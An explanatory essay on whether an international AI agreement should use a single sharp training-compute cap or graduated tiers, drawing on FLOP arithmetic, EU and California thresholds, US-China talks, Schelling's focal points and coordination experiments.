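# Sharp or Graduated Compute Limits in an International AI Agreement: Coordination and Crisis Risk

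## What is a compute limit, and what counts as crossing it?

A compute limit is a ceiling on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train an AI model. States could write one into an international agreement to try to stop or slow work on systems that might be too dangerous to build. They would then have to decide whether the limit should be sharp or graduated. A sharp limit is a single number that separates allowed training runs from violations. A graduated limit adds duties as a training run approaches the number, allows for some error, and begins with mild responses when a run exceeds it.

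Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, gave the classic reason for preferring a single number. He argued that rivals who distrust each other tend to settle on limits that stand out and that each side expects the other to notice. The worry is that any crossing of such a limit, even an accidental or wrongly suspected one, becomes a crisis. No international agreement on AI has yet tried either a single limit or a graduated one. The evidence for choosing between them comes from theory, laboratory experiments, the history of arms control and a handful of proposals, and its quality varies considerably.

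### The arithmetic of a training run

Training a model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The speed of a chip, or of a cluster of chips, is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that analogy, FLOP/s would be the car's speed. The two are easy to confuse, partly because regulators have used both. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports from developers whose training runs passed a certain number of operations and from cloud companies with clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, as Ansari explains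 in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

A developer knows what hardware it has booked, so it can work out the total before the run starts:

training compute = number of chips × effective speed of each chip × time

A chip's effective speed is lower than the speed on its data sheet because it spends part of its time waiting for data and for other chips. A common assumption is that effective speed is 40% of the data sheet speed.

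*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, provides a worked example. The institute, a research nonprofit, has drafted an illustrative treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, under which monitoring would begin at clusters of 16 H100s (data-centre chips made by Nvidia). At about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, such a cluster performs 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second and would need some 62 million seconds, or roughly two years, to reach 10^24 FLOP. The institute's own figure is 730 days. This is a minimum, because 10^15 FLOP/s is close to the chip's full rated speed. At 40% of that speed, the same cluster would need about five years.

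At the other end of the scale, 100,000 of these chips running at 40% of their rated speed perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and pass 10^25 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, a little under three days. The same calculation gives the times below, all at the same 40%.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
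| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

In a month, 1,000 chips can reach 10^24 FLOP and 100,000 chips can reach 10^26. The institute concedes that outsiders can notice the larger operation far more easily. A 10^24 run uses fewer chips and costs only around a million dollars, so enforcing a low cap means policing small and fairly cheap projects.

People disagree about which operations count toward a model's training compute. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, no agreed standard exists, and most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large mass of data. They leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act uses a broader, cumulative definition that includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 3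 × 10^24 for everything else. The model is under 10^25 FLOP if only pre-training counts, but over it by the EU's definition. Two governments could report such a run honestly and still disagree about whether it broke the limit, so an agreement would have to specify which operations count as well as the number.

### Legal triggers, treaty caps and red lines

Domestic and EU laws already use compute thresholds to trigger legal duties. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also put a model in this class on other grounds. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. Above it, developers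 must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a compute threshold, and President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on taking office.

Going over one of these thresholds is perfectly lawful. It brings obligations, and a developer that meets them may carry on.

Under a treaty cap, by contrast, states would promise that nobody under their control will train a model with more than a set amount of compute, and any run above that amount would be a breach regardless of what the finished model could do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's trigger and a hundredth of California's.

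A government can set a red line without an agreement by warning a rival that it will respond with sanctions, sabotage or force to any training run above a certain amount of compute. The rival may reject the limit or may never learn exactly where it is, and it will be deterred only to the extent that it believes the threat.

The EU's 10^25 threshold shows why this difference matters. It dates from 2023, and in April 2026 *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. This is a nuisance for a regulator, which has to supervise more models than anyone planned for, some of them not very remarkable. Each of those models would have been a violation if 10^25 had been a treaty cap, and if it had been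 a red line, the threatening state would have had to act each time or be seen not to.

Experience with legal triggers carries over to treaties only in part. Ansari takes the Biden order as proof that governments can administer reporting rules based on compute, but also points out that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers supply, with no independent technical way to check them. Relying on unchecked figures may be tolerable between a regulator and a company with a reputation to lose, but not between rival powers.

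### Where diplomacy stands

As of December 2026, no international cap on training compute is in force. Ansari surveyed the proposals in April and placed them at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but nothing they have agreed so far limits training.

The talks opened in September, around President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. A few days later, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The summit still produced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. The American and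 Chinese texts, both in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The Associated Press judged that the summit had brought no major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News, 2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's official account had a single line on the subject, about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That concerns military use of AI and does not settle how large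 a model anyone may train. The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Even some of the more ambitious proposals start with something other than a compute limit. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September that countries should begin with small agreements all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's commitments.

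The United States already restricts China's access to compute, without China's consent. US export controls bar Chinese buyers from the most advanced AI chips; the best they can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. In November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again to cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. These controls limit the supply and speed of chips, but not the total compute that a developer in either country may use in a run.

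### Why proposals use compute and not capability

Governments worry about what an AI system can do, but the main argument for limiting FLOP instead is that a developer can work out a training run's total in advance, using the calculation above. Nobody knows for certain what a model can do until after training, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worries that by then a dangerous system would already exist and might be impossible to contain. Capabilities can also arrive abruptly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer could therefore break a capability limit without any warning that it was near.

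Outsiders can also check compute, at least in principle, because large runs need buildings full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than an idea or a data set. Runs that use more compute also tend to cost more, so a threshold set at the right level applies to a few rich developers and exempts universities and hobbyists.

Compute is only a rough proxy for danger, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* concludes that regulators should use a threshold only as a filter to pick out models that need a closer look. That suits the EU's trigger but not a cap, because a model over the cap is never trained and so cannot be examined. The institute accepts that its number is a gamble, but argues that states cannot wait for a better measure. It also argues that its draft would tighten the link between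 compute and capability by restricting research into new training methods. This defence depends on the research restrictions holding, and they look harder to police than the chips.

### Deliberate, accidental and apparent crossings

A crossing is compute above a limit, or a reading that shows compute above a limit. Three quite different events can produce one.

In a deliberate crossing, a company or government decides to train a model with more compute than the limit allows, either openly or in a hidden cluster. An agreement exists to prevent this kind of crossing.

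In an accidental crossing, the compute actually exceeds the limit, but nobody intended it to. This can happen quickly on a large cluster. At 40% of rated speed, 100,000 H100s add about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP every hour, so a run planned for 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would finish above 10^25 if engineers left it going for eight extra hours. Separate teams might also cross the limit by fine-tuning the same model without adding up their compute. If a threshold is low, people might cross it without thinking about AI rules at all. The institute says it set its lowest threshold, 10^22 FLOP, high enough to avoid affecting ordinary users.

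An apparent crossing is a false alarm, in which a measurement puts a developer over the limit when it actually stayed within it. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and an inspector can establish that 100,000 chips ran for two days, but not at what share of their rated speed. At 40% the total is 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and at 60% it is just over 10^25. If the chips ran at 40% and the inspector assumes 60%, the inspector will report a violation that did not occur. Electricity readings are even less precise. Ansari notes that, on their own, they cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. Measurement errors would also cause inspectors to miss some real crossings.

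All of these may look alike at first to a foreign government that has a figure above the limit and must decide how to interpret it. Asking the other state is of limited help, because a state that broke the limit on purpose has a strong incentive to claim that the run was an overrun or that the inspector miscalculated, and an innocent state would give the same explanations.

A bright line is a single public limit: compute use below it is allowed, and use above it is a violation. Tiers are bands of compute, each with its own duties, such as notice, approval or monitoring. A buffer zone is a margin around a limit that allows for measurement error and small accidental excesses. An escalation ladder is a sequence of responses to a violation, ordered from mild to severe. An agreement can combine these designs. The institute's draft, for example, puts a monitored tier below a flat prohibition.

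## Why might a sharp line help rival states coordinate?

Rivals who want to restrain each other must settle on the same limit, and each must believe that the other will keep to it. *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (Schelling, 1957) explains how they do this, starting with people who cannot talk to each other. The article became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, published in 1960 and reissued in 1980 (Schelling, 1980).

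### Focal points

A man loses his wife in a department store, and they have not agreed where to meet. He can't easily work out where she will go, because she will go wherever she expects him to go, and she knows he is reasoning the same way. They need a place so obvious that each can be sure the other has thought of it. Schelling called such a place a focal point. It has to be conspicuous, and it should also be unique, because if the store has several lost-and-found desks, the two could go to different ones.

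People whose interests conflict can also use focal points. In one example, two parachutists land far apart and cannot communicate. Both want to meet, but each would rather the other did the walking. If their maps show a single bridge, both will head for it, even though the one who landed farther away has to walk more. Schelling called this tacit bargaining, meaning bargaining with little or no communication, and concluded that an unfair solution may be the only one the two sides can agree on.

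Schelling thought that diplomats depend on focal points even when they can talk, though less heavily. In most negotiations, each side would concede a little more rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows this, so any offer may lead to further concessions. Talks end at a point from which neither side expects the other to retreat. A negotiator who has been demanding 60% can drop to 50% and hold there, but one who drops to 49% will seem likely to concede more.

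The same would apply to a compute cap. A government that wants a cap of 10^24 FLOP but agrees to 10^25 has an obvious place to stop. If it agrees to 1.3 × 10^25, its rival has good reason to ask for 1.5 × 10^25.

### Why "no gas" held

Schelling was mainly interested in limited war, in which enemies hold back some of their weapons or spare some territory without signing an agreement. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War, although Japan used it against Chinese forces. Schelling pointed out that a limit of "some gas" would have raised many questions about how much, where, against whom, and with what warning, while "no gas" raised none. Likewise, in Korea the United States used no nuclear weapons and did not bomb across the Yalu River into China. A tacit limit on the size of nuclear weapons would have been much harder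 to hold, because no size was a more natural limit than any other.

Schelling concluded that tacit limits in general must differ from the alternatives in kind rather than degree, partly so that both sides can recognise them. He also wanted any breach to be unmistakable, after which neither side could be confident of finding another limit. Fear of this outcome makes states respect a limit that has no physical or legal basis. Some of his contemporaries argued that a small nuclear weapon was just another form of artillery. Schelling accepted that the effects might be similar, but thought the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons still mattered because both sides expected it to.

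These are one strategist's readings of history. Germany and the Western Allies could each have answered gas with gas, and fear of that retaliation is enough to explain why both held back. The simplicity of "no gas" helps to explain only why they settled on that particular limit.

Schelling also allowed exceptions that matter for a treaty. In his later book *Arms and Influence* (1966), quoted at length in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he wrote that limits in war have to be simple because the sides bargain through their actions, which leaves little room for detailed terms. With enough time and lawyers, negotiators could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. He also noted that countries at war had largely followed the Geneva rules on matters such as prisoners and the marking of hospitals. Those rules were detailed, but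 governments had worked them out beforehand.

States would negotiate a compute agreement in peacetime, and it too could include detailed provisions. Schelling's argument for simplicity therefore applies most strongly to a red line that one state announces without its rival's consent, and to the days after a suspected breach, when governments may have to improvise.

### Salami tactics

A limit also has to hold after both sides have accepted it. Salami tactics wear it down in steps that are each too small to provoke a response. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who boasted in the 1940s of slicing away his opponents' parties piece by piece. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling credited children with inventing the tactic. In his example, a child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet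 in it, then stands up, then wades, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

Compute can be increased in very small steps. Suppose that an agreement forbids only "excessively large" training runs and that everyone has so far tolerated 10^25 FLOP. A developer that starts there and makes each run 10% larger than the last will pass 10^26 FLOP on the twenty-fifth increase. No single increase would seem to justify a confrontation. A published cap of 10^25 FLOP gives the other states a reason to object to the first increase.

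It is less certain that they would do so. A run of 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP would break the cap by 1%, and few governments would want to start a dispute over that. Schelling saw the same difficulty with borders. No country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across, so every commitment has some level, usually an unclear one, below which it does not operate. Someone who wants to test a commitment can stay below that level and call each trespass a mistake. Even if the treaty allowed no margin, it would therefore be unclear in practice how far a state could exceed the cap before others responded.

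### When two states must respond together

Punishing a violation often takes more than one state. If the United States alone cuts off trade with a violator, the violator may buy what it needs from other countries, and the United States loses the business.

Suppose that two states suspect a third of exceeding the cap. If both respond, each gains 2, because the pressure works. If only one responds, it loses 3. A state that does nothing gets 0. Let p be the probability, in one state's estimation, that the other will respond. Its expected gain from responding is then:

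2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

This is above zero only if p is more than 0.6. Each state will act if it is fairly confident that the other will, and otherwise stay out. Two cautious states could both stay out even though both would prefer to act together.

A public line can give each state the confidence it lacked that the other will respond. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and the parties have promised to respond to any violation. A joint inspectorate then announces that a run used 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Each state knows that the run exceeded the cap and that the other knows it too. If each puts the chance of the other responding at 0.9, the expected payoff from responding is 5 × 0.9 − 3 = 1.5, so both respond.

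Suppose that the agreement forbids only "dangerously large" runs. Both governments may privately consider this run dangerous. But if each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other agrees, the expected value of responding is 5 × 0.5 − 3 = −0.5, so neither responds.

Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018) generalised this reasoning in *Why norms are categorical* using global games, which are models of people who want to act together but have slightly different private information. In the basic version, two witnesses each make an imperfect estimate of how serious an offence was, and each wants to punish it only if sufficiently confident that the other will. Hoffman and colleagues found that the witnesses cannot sustain a rule of punishing every offence above a certain level of seriousness unless the required confidence is exactly 50%.

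Suppose that two states measure a run separately, that either may be wrong by up to 10^24 FLOP in either direction, and that they had no prior reason to expect one total more than another. If one state's estimate is exactly at the limit of 10^25 FLOP, the other's is equally likely to be above or below it. The first state is then only 50% confident that the other's estimate is over the limit, and it needs 60% to act, so it holds back. It would need a reading of about 1.02 × 10^25 before acting. The other state reasons in the same way and also waits for 1.02 × 10^25, so the first state now needs 1.04 × 10^25. The threshold keeps rising in this way until neither state would respond to any reading.

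The slide can also lead states to respond too often. If a state loses 1 instead of 3 by responding alone, it needs only 33% confidence to respond. It will then also respond to readings slightly below the cap, and the two states will end up punishing runs that were allowed.

A rule about categories does not unravel like this. Hoffman and colleagues give an example in which an offence, such as a chemical attack, has a one in five chance of having happened, and each of two witnesses gets the answer wrong 5% of the time. A witness who finds evidence of the offence can be 79% sure that the other has found it too, which is well above 60%. There is no borderline reading at which confidence drops to a half.

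This supports Schelling's view that limits should differ in kind, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a sharp compute cap. A cap of 10^25 is the kind of rule that unravels if each state relies on its own measurements. Besides publishing the number, the states need to share a common measurement or bind themselves in advance. Hoffman and colleagues make exceptions for both, and suggest that France and the United States could enforce a limit on civilian casualties if they committed to reviewing all the estimates together at the UN. They also make an exception for an enforcer that can act alone, which is why a domestic agency can fine companies for exceeding a pollution limit. The EU and California can use compute thresholds for the same reason.

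An agreement between rivals would thus need an inspectorate whose compute figures everyone accepts. Ansari found that the technical mechanisms behind current proposals, such as meters built into chips, do not yet meet the standard governments would need. If they did, two or three tiers would coordinate states in the model just as well as a single line, provided that everyone could see which tier a run fell into and knew what response it called for.

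The model leaves out a good deal, including that a very large run would frighten states more than one slightly over the limit. Hoffman and colleagues considered a version in which punishing a worse offence brings a greater benefit. In that version a limit can hold, but only at a level that depends on the costs and benefits of punishing, so negotiators could not simply choose the level.

### Could any compute figure stand out?

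Limits of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP are poor by Schelling's standard because they differ only in degree, and nothing about the technology changes visibly between them. But Schelling accepted arbitrary lines where no better ones were available. His favourite example was the 38th parallel in Korea, which matches no feature on the ground but is on everybody's map. At least four candidates for a compute limit might be similarly recognizable.

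**"No new training"** is the closest equivalent of "no gas", and it needs no number. Inspectors would check what kind of work the chips are doing, whether training a new model or only running an old one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring that starts with this distinction, as part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

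The rule would block a lot of useful work, though, because training includes a student's homework and a hospital's image classifier as well as the largest commercial models. Exempting small runs would again require a numerical limit. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, described one version as "no big AI training", with small experiments still allowed, which means "big" has to be defined. In the same talk, in August 2025, Scher said a group of chips would count as significant at eight H100s. By November the threshold in the draft was 16. Both figures are reasonable, but neither stands out much as a number for rival states to agree on.

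**A ban on training anything larger than the largest existing model** would preserve the status quo, to which Schelling observed that negotiators are strongly drawn. President Trump's remark that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" has the same appeal. A freeze is easy to explain, and negotiators could agree to it without knowing how much compute is dangerous. But setting the limit requires knowing how much compute the largest model took, which developers often do not publish. Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates for only some of the notable models. The limit would also keep rising until the day of signature, which rewards whoever finishes a large run just beforehand. And it would stop the leading country while allowing the others to catch up. The leading country might find that unacceptable, though Schelling would not have thought it fatal, since focal points are often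 unfair.

**A round power of ten.** Round numbers attract negotiators. Schelling mentions a postwar relief fund for which governments considered many formulas before settling on 1% of each country's national product. He also asked 41 people to name a sum of money, telling them they would receive it if they all named the same one. Thirty-eight chose a power of ten, but the most popular sum, a million dollars, got only 12 votes. Roundness narrowed the choices but was not enough to get most people to name the same sum.

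*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight compute proposals, four of which specify an outright cap on training compute. All four caps are powers of ten, but the highest is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10^24. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent runs above a critical size, sets its cap at 10^25, and the other two proposals use 10^27. The proposals were not written to match each other, so they are hardly a fair test of whether governments could agree on a cap, but choosing round numbers clearly was not enough to make them converge.

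Powers of ten may be more useful once states have chosen one as the limit. The next power of ten is ten times larger, so a state that wants to raise the limit cannot easily present the change as a small adjustment. The same gap is a drawback if the limit fails, because the next obvious place to set a new one is ten times higher.

Coarse measurement might help too. Hoffman and colleagues found that a limit can survive if readings fall into only a few bands. With ten bands, and errors of at most one band, a state whose reading falls in the first band above the line can be about 67% sure that the other state's reading is also above it. In the example with two states, that is enough for both to respond. This works only if neither state has a finer estimate of its own, because a state with a finer estimate will act on it instead.

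**Negotiators are also drawn to numbers already in law**, sometimes only because nobody wants to reopen the argument. The EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26 are both well known, and two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* also start licensing or monitoring at 10^25. But the two laws set different numbers, and neither comes from Washington or Beijing. Both numbers also trigger legal duties rather than cap compute, so a treaty that used either as a cap would have to change what it means.

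None of these numbers stands out as a boundary the way a river does. "No new training" is the only candidate that differs in kind, and it is probably too broad to be acceptable. The status quo is the next most conspicuous, if developers disclose their figures. A power of ten would have to stand out mainly because the treaty named it. That is possible, since Schelling thought that a mediator's suggestion, or even a sign on the wall of the department store, could create a focal point where none had existed. But states would first have to agree on 10^24 or 10^25 by ordinary negotiation, and could rely on the number to coordinate their expectations only afterwards.

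States could coordinate on a compute cap more easily if there were a reason for the number, and at present there isn't much of one. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, which is a good argument for braking early but does not show exactly where to brake. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they would allow the thresholds to change after the treaty took effect. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B used about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so their cap would be below what developers have already reached. Being able to revise the cap is sensible given how fast training methods improve, but it weakens the expectation that the number will stay fixed, and Schelling thought a limit's authority came entirely from that expectation.

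### The case for a vague limit

Some strategists would rather not announce a line. Under a public cap of 10^25, a developer can plan a run of 9.9 × 10^24 without breaking any rule. If a government says only that it will not tolerate very large runs, the same developer might stop at 5 × 10^24 to be safe. A vague threat also leaves the government free to ignore a case it does not want to fight over.

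The United States left its threshold for responding unclear in the 1950s, when President Eisenhower and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles declared that they might or might not respond to a Chinese attack on the small island of Quemoy, depending on whether they judged it a prelude to an attack on Formosa (Taiwan). Schelling saw some merit in unpredictability. A state that cannot defend every detail of a commitment may gain from a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, much as a few randomly placed booby traps can partly make up for the lack of a reliable tripwire.

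But he also explained that a threat such as "one more step and I shoot" works only if it comes with an assurance that stopping will prevent the shot. A vague limit weakens that assurance, because a developer that does not know where the limit is cannot tell whether stopping at 5 × 10^24 will keep it safe, and may cross the line while trying to respect it. Vagueness also suits a state that acts alone much better than it suits a group. Two states that must respond together each have to predict what the other will consider too large, and a vague limit makes that harder.

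The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme suggests a better answer to developers who exploit a published limit, which is to set several limits. Singh (2012), in *Defining Our Red Lines*, argued that red lines were meant to help diplomacy and prevent conflict. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, had drawn one at the amount of 19.75% enriched uranium needed to make a single bomb after further enrichment. Singh pointed out that Iran could get around this by enriching small batches to a higher level before it had accumulated that much. He recommended several lines, covering inspectors' access and enrichment level as well as stockpile size. He was willing to keep some of them private, which would help allies plan together but would not tell Iran what to avoid. A compute agreement could likewise add lines covering cluster size or inspectors' access without making the main cap any less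 clear.

A state can also be clear about the limit and vague about the punishment. *The Art of Commitment* contrasts two articles by Dulles. In 1954 he proposed to keep the enemy guessing about when, where and how the United States would react to aggression. In 1957 he preferred to place forces in Europe that could resist a smaller attack, which would leave the final decision on all-out war to the Soviet Union. Schelling thought the second approach sounder because it gave the opponent the last clear chance to avoid war.

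Compute suits that approach fairly well. A developer can calculate how fast a run's total compute is rising and, if it knows where the cap is, halt the run before reaching it. The developer does not need to know exactly what would happen if it went past the cap, but states that have promised to enforce the cap together do, because otherwise each must again guess whether the other will act.

*Contra Schelling* objects that the strategy of coercion in *Arms and Influence* belongs to the Cold War and the period of American dominance that followed, and is a misleading guide to the present world. This objection counts against relying on threats from one dominant power, including a red line that Washington might draw for Beijing. It is weaker against the argument about focal points, which assumes only that each party would lose something if they failed to coordinate. If anything, more governments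 would have to recognise the same limit in a world with more AI powers.

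## Do people and states in fact converge on clear lines?

Schelling's evidence for focal points was informal, like his poll of 41 people on a sum of money. Researchers have since tested parts of his argument in controlled experiments, mostly on students playing for small sums, and two political scientists have looked for a similar pattern in national borders. None of this work is about compute. Some of the experiments test whether people can settle on the same option, as negotiators must when they choose a cap. Others test whether a group will make sacrifices to avoid a danger, which is closer to the problem of complying with a cap.

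### Settling on the same option

In the simplest experiment, two people who cannot communicate each choose a label, and both win the same money if their labels match, whichever label it is. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden studied such games in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015) lists their work among several studies in which people matched significantly more often than they would by choosing at random.

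Schelling expected an obvious solution to work even when it favoured one side, as with the parachutist who has the longer walk to the bridge. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested this with two labels, X and Y. When a match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, so randomly paired players would match 64% of the time. The researchers then changed the payoffs so that a match paid one player $5 and the other $6, with the label determining who got the extra dollar. According to Parravano and Poulsen's account of the results, 33% of players in one role chose X, compared with 61% in the other. The expected matching rate fell to 46%, slightly below the 50% that coin tosses would produce.

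Perhaps people would rely more on the label if more money were at stake. Parravano and Poulsen tested this with 288 students at the University of East Anglia, each of whom played once. Every student received two slips of paper, marked A and B, and sealed one in an envelope. If both players chose the same letter, the equal version of the game paid them the same amount, and the unequal version paid one of them 20% more.

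| Lower payoff for a match | Expected matches, equal payoffs | Expected matches, unequal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 75% | 50% |
| £5 | 72% | 50% |
| £15 | 96% | 50% |

With £15 each at stake and equal payoffs, 47 of the 48 students chose A. With unequal payoffs, the students split about evenly between A and B however much they stood to win.

Governments choosing a compute cap are in a coordination game with unequal payoffs. A country with very large clusters gives up more under a cap of 10^24 FLOP than a country that could not have passed 10^25 anyway, and both know it. If a one-dollar difference in payoffs can stop people from using an obvious label to coordinate, the United States and China are unlikely to settle on a cap because it is a round number.

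The letter A on a slip of paper is a weak focal point, though, and a stronger one, such as the only bridge on a map, might still have worked despite a small difference in payoffs. The players also could not talk, whereas governments can bargain over the cap, compensate whoever loses by it and put the agreement in writing. The experiments are therefore mainly evidence against the hope that rivals will settle on a cap without negotiating.

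### Holding back from a known danger

Agreeing on a number does not guarantee that anyone will make the sacrifices needed to respect it. Barrett and Dannenberg studied this problem with a game about a shared disaster in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), and extended the work in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). Together the two papers compare five versions of the game, each played by 100 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten.

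Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common project. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group, including the contributor. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. The chips stood for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions and the €15 for the damage from passing a climate tipping point, but the instructions did not mention the climate. To reach 150, the average student had to contribute all ten 10-cent chips and five €1 chips. Before deciding, the students proposed a group total and pledged individual contributions, but both were non-binding.

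In one version, all the students knew that the group needed 150 chips. In the others, they knew only a range centred on 150, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the exact target after they had contributed.

| Chips needed | Average group total | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 154 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had a 30–80% chance | 80% |
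| 140–160 | 117 | none | 55% |
| 135–165 | 113 | none | 46% |
| 100–200 | 77 | none for certain; 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between the second and third rows, where Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted it would. A student who withholds one expensive chip saves €1 and forgoes the 5 cents the chip would have paid back. If the target is certain and the group is exactly on it, withholding the chip also triggers the €15 loss, so nobody gains by withholding it.

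If the target could be anywhere in a range 10 chips wide, one chip changes the chance of disaster by 10%, which is worth €1.50 to the student. Adding the 5 cents gives €1.55, so the chip is still worth buying. If the range is 20 chips wide, one chip changes the chance by only 5% and is worth 80 cents in total. A selfish student then keeps the euro, although this costs the group €8. The tipping point is a range of 15.8 chips.

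As the range widened, the students' average proposal for the group rose from 152 chips to 166, while their average contribution fell by half. An observer who saw only the proposals and pledges would have thought the groups with the vaguest target were the most ambitious. Announcements of strict AI limits may likewise be a poor guide to what governments will do when they disagree about where the danger lies.

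The second row does not quite fit Schelling's argument. A group there needed 155 chips to be safe, which ten people cannot divide equally, so no individual share stood out as 15 did in the first version. These groups still contributed as much as the groups with a neat target. The likely loss from falling short seems to have mattered more for cooperation than the neatness of the number.

People do not always need to know a danger point to within a few percent, because the uncertainty they can tolerate depends on the size of the loss. If the disaster had cost each student €150, a chip would have been worth €1.55 even with the target anywhere between 100 and 200, and cooperation could in theory have held. Other experiments suggest that cooperation does not always break down so abruptly. In some of these, players take from a shared resource of uncertain size and get nothing if they take too much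 between them, which resembles a compute limit more closely than buying chips does. According to Barrett and Dannenberg's review, players who are less certain of the size tend to overestimate it, take more and expect others to take more too, but only when the uncertainty grows a great deal.

People contribute more when disaster lies at an unknown point than when there is no threat of disaster. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), another 100 students played without a target or the €15 loss, so each missing chip did a little harm but there was no sudden disaster. Their groups contributed 49 chips on average, compared with 77 when the target lay somewhere between 100 and 200, and 151 when it was exactly 150. The uncertain target thus raised contributions by more than half, but nearly every group still contributed so little that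 it was certain to suffer the loss.

### Playing more than once

The Magdeburg students each made one decision, whereas states deal with each other for decades and can watch what the others do. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the situation of states, with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. They played in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player began with $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common account in each round, then saw what everyone else had paid. If the group's total fell short of a target, its members lost 90% of their remaining money.

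Groups that knew the target was $120 contributed $119 on average, and 90% of them reached it. Groups that knew only that the target was between $0 and $240 had an average 42% chance of reaching it. An earlier experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues compared the same two conditions and produced similar figures, 100% and about 42%.

Groups that knew the target were clearly more successful, but the gap in contributions was much smaller than the gap in success. The groups with an uncertain target paid in $101, only 15% less than the others. Their chance of success was poor mainly because $101 is not much when the target may be as high as $240. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that the best total for such a group was about $107, because the extra safety from paying more was not worth the money. Purely selfish players would have paid about $11. These groups were therefore cooperating nearly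 as well as they could, and their cooperation did not collapse as it had in Magdeburg. Repetition may explain this, although the two games also differed in group size and in what contributions cost.

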